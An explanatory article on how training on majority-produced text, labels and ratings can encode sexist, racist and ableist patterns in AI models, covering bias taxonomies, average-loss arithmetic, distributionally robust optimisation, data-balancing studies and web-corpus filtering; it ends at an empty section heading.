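# How Training on Majority Opinion Can Encode Sexist, Racist and Ableist Patterns in AI Models

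## What does it mean for a model to be trained on majority opinion?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. People produced most of those examples by writing web pages, sorting comments into hateful and harmless, or picking the better of two answers. Training combines all this material into one set of numbers, and what most contributors wrote or chose influences those numbers most. The model can therefore reproduce a prejudice that most contributors hold against women, racial minorities or disabled people. It can also misread a group that most contributors know little about, even if none of them is hostile. Researchers have measured sexist, racist and ableist patterns in models (ableism is prejudice or discrimination against disabled people, including the habit of treating non-disabled life as the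 norm).

"Trained on majority opinion" is shorthand for the influence that majority views have on a model, mostly as a by-product of how training works. Developers do not poll the public and build the most popular view into the model.

### How a model learns, and where opinions enter

A language model, the system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early predictions are close to random. The training program compares each prediction with the word that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that word more probable. After training on enough text, the model assigns plausible probabilities to "right", "around" and "back", and selects among them partly by chance.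 The goal of the adjustments is a low average error across all the examples, which favours whatever is common.

Training a model to predict the next word does not separate facts from stereotypes. English text often describes nurses as working in hospitals and as being women, and both patterns help the model make predictions. Telling the fact from the stereotype takes a social or moral judgement, which is not part of the training calculation.

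People's opinions enter a model at three points, the first of which is the training text. OpenAI uses public web pages, forums and blogs, material from partner organisations, and content supplied by its users, trainers and researchers. It filters out hate speech, adult content and spam. This kind of filter can catch slurs, but it is much less effective against the many ordinary sentences in which the doctor is "he".

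Majority opinion can also enter a model through labels. To build a program that detects hateful comments, developers ask annotators, people paid or asked to label examples, to mark each comment as hateful or not, and often keep only the answer that most of them gave. Majority opinion can also enter through preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters preferred. Companies still use both web text and human raters to build current systems. In its July 2026 documentation for the model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes collecting text from public websites with its own crawler and hiring crowd workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

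Sources other than majority opinion also shape a finished chatbot. In the later stages of training, Anthropic aims to instill values set out in its own document, called Claude's constitution. OpenAI increasingly uses synthetic data, or examples generated by models, partly to supplement human data where they are sparse or lopsided. Both a company's written values and synthetic data can counteract majority opinion, though synthetic data can also pass on whatever the generating model had absorbed.

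### Three meanings of "majority"

The word "majority" can refer to most of the data, most of the raters, or the socially dominant group. People tend to confuse these meanings, but they can differ. The clearest example is women, who make up about half the population but are not the socially dominant group.

Women are half the world's population, but they can still be a minority in the text a model is trained on. In the news, for example, UN Women (2025) reported that women made up 26% of the people whom stories were about or quoted, according to the latest results of the Global Media Monitoring Project. That share has risen only nine points in the project's thirty years. The gender of reporters explains little of the gap. Women were 41% of reporters, and women made up 29% of the subjects in their stories, compared with 24% in men's. At those rates, about seven in ten subjects would still not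 be women even if women wrote every story. News is only one part of a model's training text, and other kinds of writing may have a different balance.

If a company recruits raters so that exactly half are women, the opinions it collects may stay much the same. The United Nations Development Programme's *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023) used surveys from 80 countries and territories that are home to 85% of the world's population, and found that close to nine in ten people held at least one bias against women. Conceição (2023), director of the office that produced the figures, reported in *Index shows how social norms can drive gender gaps* that there was no substantial difference between women and men.

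The nine-in-ten figure needs careful interpretation because it includes anyone who gave even one biased answer across the index's seven indicators. On the violence indicator, anything above "never" on a ten-point scale counts as biased. The individual questions are more informative. UNDP found that almost half of people thought men make better political leaders than women do, and 43% thought men make better business executives. Neither view is quite a majority opinion, but both are common enough that a gender-balanced pool of raters could easily include many people who hold them.

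Social dominance does not depend on a group's size. Under apartheid, white South Africans held nearly all the power even though Black South Africans outnumbered them. Sociologists therefore use "minority group" for people who are singled out for unequal treatment, whatever their share of the population, and some have applied the term to women since the early 1950s.

In training, the majority is whoever supplies most of the text, labels or ratings, even if they are not most of the population. A social group, including women, can be a minority if it has a small share of that material or little weight in it. Social power still matters indirectly, because powerful groups can more easily publish, get quoted and decide what the labels mean.

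### Two different failures

A model can work less well for a group, or it can express a prejudiced view of that group. Both are often called "bias", and they are easy to confuse because both can show up as a numerical gap between groups. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) uses "capability fairness" to mean that a model performs equally well across groups, or unequally for a good reason, and treats negative or stereotyped portrayal as a separate problem.

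Poor performance hurts people who use the system or whose cases it handles. A stereotype can also hurt people who have no contact with the system because, as Rauh and colleagues point out, the person a sentence describes may not be the person reading it. This kind of prejudice may also be invisible in any single output. "He was a doctor" is harmless by itself, and the problem appears only across many outputs, if the model makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context doesn't specify one.

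The distinction matters in practice because the repairs differ. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this with two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on hospital records to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the data includes too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more of their records and retrains the model, which then improves for women. In the second, her co-worker trains a model to predict which applicants would make good lab technicians, using résumés and the ratings that people gave them. It scores women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more résumés from women, but the results do not change.

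Unlike the heart-attack model, which lacked information about women, the hiring model had plenty, but it came from people who rated women more harshly. Each new résumé came with another such rating, so more data should, if anything, make the model copy the raters more faithfully. Deleting the gender field would not reliably help either, because other details in a résumé correlate with gender.

### Seven sources of harm

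Suresh and Guttag put some notation on why the same remedy worked once and failed once. Let X and Y be the things a developer would ideally know, such as a candidate's background and true ability. Three steps then separate the world from the model:

- a sampling function s selects which people end up in the dataset;
- two measurement functions, r and t, turn X and Y into recorded stand-ins X′ and Y′ (a résumé, a rating);
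- training fits a function f that predicts Y′ from X′.

Collecting more records changes only s. That was enough for the heart-attack model, but in the hiring case the fault was in t, the step that turned ability into a rating, so the new records had the same fault. The framework names seven overlapping categories of places where things can go wrong. It does not sort them by these two failures, but most fit one clearly better than the other.

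*Historical bias* arises when the world as it is or was leads to a model with harmful outcomes, even if developers measure and sample perfectly. The standard example is word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Embeddings trained on ordinary text associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men, and those trained on one decade's writing reflect that decade's biases. Historical bias is the main way that training on collected text produces a prejudiced model. More text of the same kind will not help, because the text is already an accurate record. Suresh and Guttag suggest over- or under-sampling instead, since a deliberately unrepresentative sample might help.

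*Representation bias* occurs when the sample contains too little of some part of the population, and the model then usually works worse for that group. Careless sampling is one cause. About 45% of the 1.2 million labelled pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it was worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Pakistan or India. Careful sampling does not remove the problem. If pregnant people are 5% of the adults a medical model is for, they will make up only 5% of even a perfectly representative sample.

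*Measurement bias* comes from how features and labels are chosen, collected or computed. These are nearly always proxies, and a proxy misleads when it oversimplifies what it stands for, or when its method or accuracy varies between groups. Arrest records are a poor proxy for crime where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, since the same conduct there produces more arrests. COMPAS, an American tool that predicts reoffending, relied on such proxies, and it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. In this case the model is less accurate for a group, and its errors also match an existing prejudice. Suresh and Guttag count annotators' prejudices as measurement bias. Their 2021 paper predates ChatGPT, but preference training also fits, because a rater's choice serves as the proxy for a good answer.

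*Aggregation bias* arises when developers fit a single model to groups that call for different treatment. This implicitly assumes that the relation between input and label, p(Y′|X′), is the same for everyone. One team studying the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago hired people from the community to interpret them. Some phrases that would signal aggression elsewhere turned out to be lyrics by a local rapper. A model that misses such differences may not be optimal for any group or, where representation bias is also present, may suit only the dominant group. This is primarily a performance failure, though teenagers whose posts are mislabeled as aggressive might reasonably call it discrimination.

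Medicine is also prone to aggregation bias, because the same condition, such as a heart attack, can look different in women and men. Adding records from women will therefore fix a model only if it is flexible enough to learn both patterns.

*Learning bias* arises when modelling choices widen gaps in performance between different examples in the data. One such choice is what the model is trained to minimise, since it can score well overall and still do badly on a few examples. Another is shrinking a model to make it cheaper to run, because a model with limited capacity keeps what it learned about the most frequent features and loses more of what it learned about rare ones. Privacy methods that limit how much a model can reveal about any one training example also reduce the influence of under-represented data. All of these choices make a model work worse for small groups, even when no contributor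 is prejudiced.

The other two sources come after training. *Evaluation bias* occurs when the test data do not represent the people who will use the system. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so face-analysis programs could perform badly on them and still score well overall. *Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a model was built for and the way people use it, as when courts base the length of a sentence partly on a score meant to predict future crime.

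### What the failures do to people

Suresh and Guttag divide the consequences into two kinds of harm, following earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues. Allocative harm means withholding opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or medical care, from certain people or groups. Representational harm means stigmatising or stereotyping them. One example in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) is a search engine that returns more men than women for "doctor". Such results can affect what people believe about women, and so women's standing in society, even without denying anyone a job.

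Researchers often leave "stereotyping" and "demeaning" vague. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines them more tightly. A stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders, and it treats a trait as a sign of truly belonging to the group. The paper's example is "Gay men are not very masculine." A demeaning statement, such as calling bisexual people messed up, also sets a group apart, but it disempowers the group without treating any trait as a sign of belonging. The paper also defines erasure as ignoring socially important differences, for instance by denying that bisexuality exists.

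Under this definition, a stereotype can be flattering. Corvi and colleagues include benevolent sexism, the myth of the model minority, and "inspiration porn", which presents disabled people as inspiring for living ordinary lives. A test for hostile language alone would miss all of these.

Both failures can cause allocative harm. The heart-attack model did not encode an opinion of women, but its errors could deprive them of treatment. The hiring model reproduced a low opinion of women and denied them jobs. A chatbot that tells stories full of male surgeons causes representational harm. Rauh and colleagues note that representational harm often contributes to allocative harm, since stereotypes help to justify unequal treatment, but the link is difficult to measure. The language-model benchmarks they reviewed in 2022 scored the models' outputs, and none directly tested whether anyone had lost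 resources or opportunities.

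## Why does minimising average error favour the larger group?

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where "loss" is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. Suppose the people in the data belong to K groups, and group k makes up a share α_k of the data. If R_k is the average loss (or "risk") for that group, the average over everyone is

R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + α_K R_K

Minimising average error favours the larger group, even if nobody intends it or dislikes the smaller group, because the average weights each group's loss by its share of the data. If one group makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, cutting the larger group's loss by one point lowers the average by 0.9, while the same cut for the smaller group lowers it by only 0.1. Training therefore favours a change that saves the larger group one point, even if it adds almost nine points to the smaller group's loss.

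*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the outcome "representation disparity", in which the average loss is low but some group's loss is high because it makes up a small share of the data. The paper's opening example is a speech recogniser with high overall accuracy but systematically high error rates on minority accents.

### One answer for two groups

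A model might have to give one number for everybody when the true value is +1 for 90% of people and −1 for the other 10%. For example, a slang phrase might be hostile (+1) when most people use it but friendly (−1) within one small community.

If 90% of people hold the value 1, 10% hold the value −1, and the loss is the squared error, then the average loss for an answer θ is 0.9(θ − 1)² + 0.1(θ + 1)², which is lowest at θ = 0.8. Each person pulls the answer towards their own value in proportion to their distance from it, and at 0.8 the two groups' pulls balance (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.1 × 1.8). Because the majority is nine times as large, the minority ends up nine times as far from the answer. Squaring those distances gives a loss of 0.04 for each person in the majority and 3.24 for each person in the minority, which is 81 times as high.

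With absolute error, the loss is the distance itself, so each person has the same pull on the answer however far away they are. The best answer is exactly +1, because moving it a small step d towards the minority would raise the majority's contribution to the average error by 0.9d and lower the minority's by only 0.1d. The minority has no influence on the answer, and would still have none if it made up 49% of the population.

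A developer could instead require every group to have the same loss. The answer would then be 0 and each group's loss would be 1, but the average loss would rise from 0.36 to 1. The table compares the options using squared error.

| Answer | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (lowest average squared error) | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| +1 (lowest average absolute error) | 0 | 4 | 0.40 |
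| 0 (equal losses) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 or −1, depending on the group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the model receives each person's group as an input. It can then answer +1 for one group and −1 for the other, and both losses fall to zero. The sacrifice arises only when one answer must serve both groups, or when the model cannot tell them apart. (This is the situation behind aggregation bias.)

Most real systems have imperfect information about each person. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) analyses a model that receives a noisy version of its input and no information about group membership. The noise flattens the line that the model fits, which pulls its predictions towards the overall average. Groups whose average is far from the overall average therefore get large errors. The larger group's average tends to be closer because that group contributes more to the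 overall average. Better information about individuals can therefore partly substitute for a group label.

Building a separate model for each group is not an obvious solution either. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) tried this in preliminary experiments for *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, and error rates went up for both groups because each model learned from fewer examples, all from one group.

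### A single score can hide the failure

Developers often use an average to test a model as well as to train it, and an average can conceal differences in accuracy between groups. In the well-known study *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph, and broke down the results by gender and skin type together. Several programs were significantly less accurate for dark-skinned women, as Zhioua and Binkytė (2023) report in *Shedding Light on Underrepresentation and Sampling Bias in Machine Learning*. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because, as *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) explains, racial categories change over time and between places, and people within one category can look very different.

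An overall score could easily hide errors concentrated in a small group. On the benchmark where only 4.4% of the faces belonged to dark-skinned women, a program that was wrong about all of them and right about everyone else would still score 95.6%. Reporting results for women and men separately would reveal some of the problem, but the program's accuracy on lighter-skinned women would still raise the women's score.

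The +1/−1 example also shows why compression and privacy training, two of the causes of learning bias, disadvantage small groups. A model that stores one number per group makes no errors. If a developer compresses it to a single number, the number with the lowest average error is again 0.8.

Differential privacy, the standard technique for protecting privacy during training, limits how far any one training example can move the model and adds random noise. People whom the model serves badly pull hardest on it, so the limit affects them most. Suppose nobody in the worked example can pull harder than someone at a distance of 0.9. The balance point then moves from 0.8 to 0.9, and the minority's loss rises from 3.24 to 3.61.

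How much this matters in practice depends on how uneven the group sizes are. Zhioua and Binkytė cite experiments by Farrand and colleagues in which imbalanced data had little effect on discrimination until the imbalance was extreme, such as 99.9% to 0.1%. The effect was greater in models trained to protect privacy. Researchers are still working on the conflict between privacy and accuracy for the worst-served group. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) proposes a way to protect privacy while training for the group with the lowest accuracy.

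### When badly served users leave

The disparity can also grow over time. Hashimoto and colleagues model a service whose developers regularly retrain it on data from current users. In each round, new users arrive and some existing users stay, but the higher a group's loss, the smaller the fraction of its members who stay. A group that the model serves badly therefore supplies less data for the next model, which then serves it even worse.

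One of the retention rules in the paper sets the fraction of users who stay at e^(−loss). In the +1/−1 example with squared error, 96% of the majority and 4% of the minority stay, so out of 100 users, about 86 of the 90 majority members remain and fewer than one of the 10 minority members. Ignoring newcomers, the minority's share of the data falls from 10% to less than half a percent in one round.

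Minimising average error can also disadvantage one of two groups that start out equal in size. With half the users at +1 and half at −1, the answer that minimises squared error is 0, and both groups have the same loss. But if chance makes one group slightly larger, the answer shifts towards it, and more users in the smaller group leave. Hashimoto and colleagues show that, under this retention rule, any small disturbance eventually upsets the balance. With absolute error, no retention rule can prevent this, because the answer jumps to whichever group is larger. They also simulated a classifier that started with 1,000 users in each of two groups and similar, high accuracy for both. After 500 rounds, almost no data came from one of the groups.

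The paper models what could happen and does not track a real service losing its minority users. Its model also assumes that people are free to leave, which suits a phone keyboard or voice assistant better than a hospital or court.

### Training for the people with the highest losses

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a remedy, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), that does not require the developer to know who belongs to which group. Instead of the ordinary average loss, DRO minimises the highest average loss that reweighting the data within a set limit could produce. In practice, examples with a loss below a threshold drop out of the calculation, and those above it count according to the square of the excess. If the model is failing a group, many of that group's members will be above the threshold, so training concentrates on them even though nobody has labelled them by group.

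The developer must assume a minimum size for the smallest group. For a group with share α, the paper sets the limit on reweighting at (1/α − 1)². For a minority, this limit allows the reweighted data to consist of that group alone, so the worst-case average is at least the group's own loss. Reducing the worst case therefore lowers an upper bound on every group's loss, as long as no group is smaller than the developer assumed. In a version of the +1/−1 example with absolute error and a 10% minority, ordinary training gives the majority's answer, while DRO gives an answer close to 0.

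Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete, using 366,361 tweets in two dialects that they call African-American English and Standard-American English. They trained simple models that predict each word from the one before it, with African-American English making up between 10% and 90% of the tweets. Crowd workers then each used one of the models to retype ten tweets in one of the dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how user numbers would change.

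For the minority dialect, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85, while the figures for the majority dialect fell slightly. This is encouraging, but the workers were copying tweets the researchers had assigned, not necessarily in their own dialect, and the models were tiny by current standards. Oddly, satisfaction ended up higher for the minority dialect than for the majority one. The workers' comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss did not capture.

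The guarantee weakens quickly as groups get smaller. The limit on reweighting is 81 for a 10% group and 9,801 for a 1% group. At 1%, the method guards against high losses on almost any 1% of the data, which might be the worst-served members of a group that the model serves well overall. Training then improves results for them and may do little for the actual minority. Mislabelled examples and deliberate sabotage also produce high losses, and the method cannot distinguish them from a neglected group. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss examples may not match the groups that have suffered discrimination.

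Whether the trade is fair is also open to question. The paper is inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off group as well off as possible, and it acknowledges the objection that this principle is extremely risk-averse. In the +1/−1 example, giving a tenth of the population equal treatment nearly triples the average loss.

### How these methods have fared since

When developers do know the groups, they can use a more direct version called Group DRO. It looks for the model that minimises

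max over z of (z₁L₁ + z₂L₂ + … + z_G L_G)

where L_g is the loss of group g and the weights z are non-negative and add up to one. The maximum is reached by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss, as *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) points out, so the method minimises that group's loss. A group's share of the data no longer determines how much it counts.

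The idea is still widely used. *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (2026) applies it to speech models, with a penalty that keeps the weights from becoming too unequal. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies it to language models, treating sentences with gendered language as one group and sentences with religious terms as another. The groups can also be something other than people, such as the levels of difficulty in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

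Its record in independent tests is mixed. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on image classifiers with very small minority groups, most of which had eight training examples. One classifier had to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using training data in which hair colour was strongly linked to gender. After ordinary training, it scored 100% for every group on the training photographs. On new photographs, it was right 80.3% of the time overall, but only 38.2% of the time for the group it served worst.

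The classifier had memorised its few minority examples without learning anything that carried over to new ones. This is a serious problem for Group DRO, which finds neglected groups by their high training loss. Once the model has memorised a group's examples, that loss is close to zero and the group no longer appears neglected. Delzer and Bender needed an unusually strong penalty on large parameters to make memorising harder.

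Most of the methods Delzer and Bender compared improved average accuracy across groups, but Group DRO usually gained less than methods that target the misleading feature directly. They applied Group DRO to models that had already finished ordinary training, which is not how developers normally use it, so the comparison may understate what it can do. Even with normal use, Group DRO would need group labels, which developers often lack. Choosing good settings would also remain unreliable with so few minority examples to check against. Delzer and Bender also note that ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods in some earlier benchmarks.

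Equal results can also come from making everyone worse off. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, ran the original DRO method on law student data, with outcomes coded as 0 or 1. It predicted roughly 0.5 for everybody. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 0.073 to 0.001, but no group was better off, and the worst-served group's squared error rose from 0.198 to 0.250.

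On celebrity photographs, the same method did raise the worst-served group's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 70.2 to 74.3, but the overall score dropped from 91.4 to 77.5. Wang and colleagues' own method looks for the most even losses among models whose average loss is already about as low as possible. It scored 75.7 for the worst-served group and 91.9 overall. They had an interest in making the older method look weak, but the result does suggest that helping the worst-served group need not make the model much worse for everyone else.

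Other recent work supports some of these doubts. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* warns that DRO can fit a model to outliers and noise, and that better results for the worst-served group do not guarantee smaller gaps between groups. The make-up of the minority group may also change between training and use. In tests reported in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), such a change cut one rival method's worst-group accuracy on celebrity photographs by about 34.7%.

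Some groups are harder to predict than others, so a method based only on the highest loss may keep prioritising a group that it cannot help any further. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) therefore compares each group's result with a baseline and with the best result possible for that group. It then prioritises the group that has received the smallest share of its possible improvement.

### Does more data from the minority help?

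It depends on why the model fails the group. Chen and colleagues split each group's error into three parts:

- *noise* is the error that would remain even with the best possible predictions from the recorded information;
- *bias*, in a purely statistical sense, is the gap between those best predictions and what this type of model typically predicts;
- *variance* is the error that comes from having trained on one particular sample and not another.

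The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in variance, bias and noise. More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new kinds of information about people reduce noise.

In the +1/−1 example, the minority's whole loss of 3.24 is bias in this sense. The best prediction for the group is −1, but a model restricted to one number would still predict 0.8 after training on a million more people in the same proportions. Adding only minority members until the groups are equal would move the prediction to 0, which lowers the minority's loss but raises the majority's. A model that could make a different prediction for each group would lower the minority's loss without raising the majority's.

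Chen and colleagues trained a model on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and it missed high earners more often among women than among men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut that gap by 40%. But their projections suggested that a gap of about four percentage points would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

Missing information may be part of the remaining problem. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded details may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help. In another test, which predicted book ratings from review text, they estimated that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

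They also found a case in which predictions were not most accurate for the largest group. They used a model to predict deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, of whom 70.8% were white and 3.4% Hispanic. The model had its lowest error for Hispanic patients. A group that makes up a small share of the data is at risk of being poorly served, but the model's error also depends on how hard the group's cases are to predict.

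Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an explanation of when a group's share matters. They kept the amount of training data fixed and varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. For some groups this made almost no difference. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this stage of its training included any. But a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on any from that source.

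They argue that the difference lies in the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes from an input before giving an answer. If people from two groups with the same diagnosis have similar representations, the model learns about one group from examples of the other. Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for models in which only the last stage is retrained. If the groups' representations differ by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the mix of training data can alter a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

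Alloula and colleagues then tried the idea on two large radiology models. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by the type or angle of the image raised average accuracy across those groups by about three percentage points. It therefore makes sense to check whether balancing the data will help before spending money on it, but the results don't justify ignoring minorities. The study used coarse categories such as white and non-white, which can hide differences within each group, and the researchers warn that others could misuse the findings to avoid investing in data about marginalised groups.

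More data can widen the gap between groups. Zhioua and Binkytė trained models on Dutch census records, starting with 100 men and two women and adding randomly chosen women until the numbers were equal. The gap between women's and men's results grew on all but one measure. It also grew when they started with few men and added more. It shrank when they added only women with the favourable outcome.

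A likely reason is that any inequality in how women fare shows quite clearly in the records of a hundred women but barely in the records of two. The models did rely more on a person's sex as the data became more balanced. *On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues, 2025) adds that when the data contain a strong disparity, small or lopsided training sets tend to make discrimination look milder than it is. Some of the growth may therefore have been an existing disparity becoming easier to detect.

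These training sets never exceeded 200 people, so the result does not contradict the improvement that Chen and colleagues found between 1,000 and 10,000. The studies also differ in that Chen and colleagues enlarged the whole sample, while Zhioua and Binkytė changed the balance between the groups. Chen and colleagues explicitly set aside historical bias in the labels, so their case for collecting more data does not cover records of biased decisions, such as the harsh ratings of women in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example.

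## Whose writing and opinions does a language model learn?

A model that can output only one number must either give a value between the groups' answers or match the larger group's answer. A language model is less restricted because it assigns a probability to every possible next word at each step. It can represent both common and rare continuations, and its training loss is lowest when their probabilities match their proportions in the training text.

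### Why the best prediction copies the proportions

For each word of the training text, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is near zero if the model was almost certain of that word, and very large if the model had almost ruled it out. Suppose 70% of comparable passages continue with "he" and 30% with "she". If the model gives "he" a probability of q and "she" the rest, its average loss is

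L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.69 for an even split and 1.39 for a model that puts 99% on "he". The same reasoning shows that, for any number of continuations, the average loss −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ is lowest when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, where pᵢ is continuation i's share of the text.

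The 30% of passages that continue with "she" keep their full weight. A base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text and has had no further tuning, is therefore closer to a proportional sample of its sources than to a majority vote. (The minority's share can still vanish if the program running the model always picks the likeliest word.)

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that this type of loss itself flattens differences within groups, because it favours likelier text. The arithmetic doesn't support that as a general claim, since a model that drops the rarer continuation has a higher loss. They did find flattened answers, but all four models they tested were chat models, so later tuning may have been the cause.

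*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) adds modest support for this. It put 59 survey questions about the economy, as mock interviews, to three base models and their tuned versions. To match the human answers, 25% to 27% of the base models' answers would have had to move to another option, compared with 37% to 46% of the tuned versions' answers. The support is modest because assuming an even split between the options would have been off by 27%, though the base models clearly beat the even split on a measure that treats near misses as smaller errors.

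### Who writes the text

Someone who posts a thousand comments has far more weight in the training text than someone who posts one, and a person who never writes online has none. Developers then change the proportions by deciding how much of each source to use. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that filtered web pages made up about 60% of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and Wikipedia about 3%.

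Most of the web pages come from Common Crawl, a free public archive. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines who made them, using the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites. Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Most of the sites that the researchers could locate were American or British, and the individuals who had sites tended to work in creative or media jobs. The researchers chose not to infer anyone's race or gender, so we can't learn from the study what share of the sites' creators were women or Black.

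Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a cleaned-up collection of about 365 million web pages from a 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the sampled pages. India has the second-largest English-speaking population, but it hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria hosted 0.03% as many. Server location is only a rough guide to where a page was written, since many foreign websites use American data centres, but that seems unlikely to explain gaps this large.

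Forum users also influence which pages enter training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, describe OpenWebText, a popular collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. They also used a database of notable people to identify and count people named in Common Crawl pages. About 21% were women, compared with the 26% that UN Women reported for the news.

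### What the filters remove

Developers filter this material before training. The makers of C4 deleted every page that contained any word on a blocklist. The list, which includes "sex", was originally written to keep obscene words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues used a program that estimates a page's dialect from its wording, and found that the blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English.

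Of the identity terms checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. In a small sample of those pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to catch, but the list also deleted discussions of same-sex marriage.

African American English would be scarce even without the blocklist. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for the dialect, which they call African American Language, in 12 open collections. It made up 0.07% of the documents in C4 and would have made up only 0.11% without the blocklist. In the other general collections, the figure ranged from 0.007% to 0.18%.

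Even these numbers are probably too high. Three native speakers checked texts from C4 that the dialect program had picked out, and found recognisable features of the dialect in fewer than half. The share was lowest, at 23%, among texts where the program's confidence scores were highest. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

Newer filters use a model to judge a page's "quality". A typical one learns to tell trusted sources, such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit, from random web pages, and developers keep the pages that look most like the trusted ones. Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 language, toxicity and quality filters were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. Lucy and colleagues found that quality filters tended slightly to give lower scores to the websites of people in less prestigious jobs. They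 also cite a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, in which GPT-3's filter gave higher scores to high-school newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

The pattern has exceptions. The filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations have professional editors. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's wealth and the scores of its pages. But pages from Asia tended to score badly, partly because language detectors misclassified product names or bilingual pages as non-English.

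The results for women are mixed too. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests, the C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. But a quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages removed 33% of the sentences naming Western women and 45% of those naming Western men. If mentions of people fell at the same rates as sentences, that filter would raise women's share of mentions from 21% to about 25%.

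*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) later examined about 73,000 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist had flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people, compared with 61% for women and 47% for men. These rates don't measure how often filters remove sentences about each group from the web as a whole. Two students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the filters disagreed.

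Developers have a practical reason to use quality filters, which can raise a model's scores on general benchmarks. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the DataComp project chose its filter for this reason. But as Deas and colleagues point out, such benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so scores would hardly change if a filter removed it. Outsiders often can't check what was removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that some, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not describe any filtering of harmful text.

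### Writing about a group and writing by it

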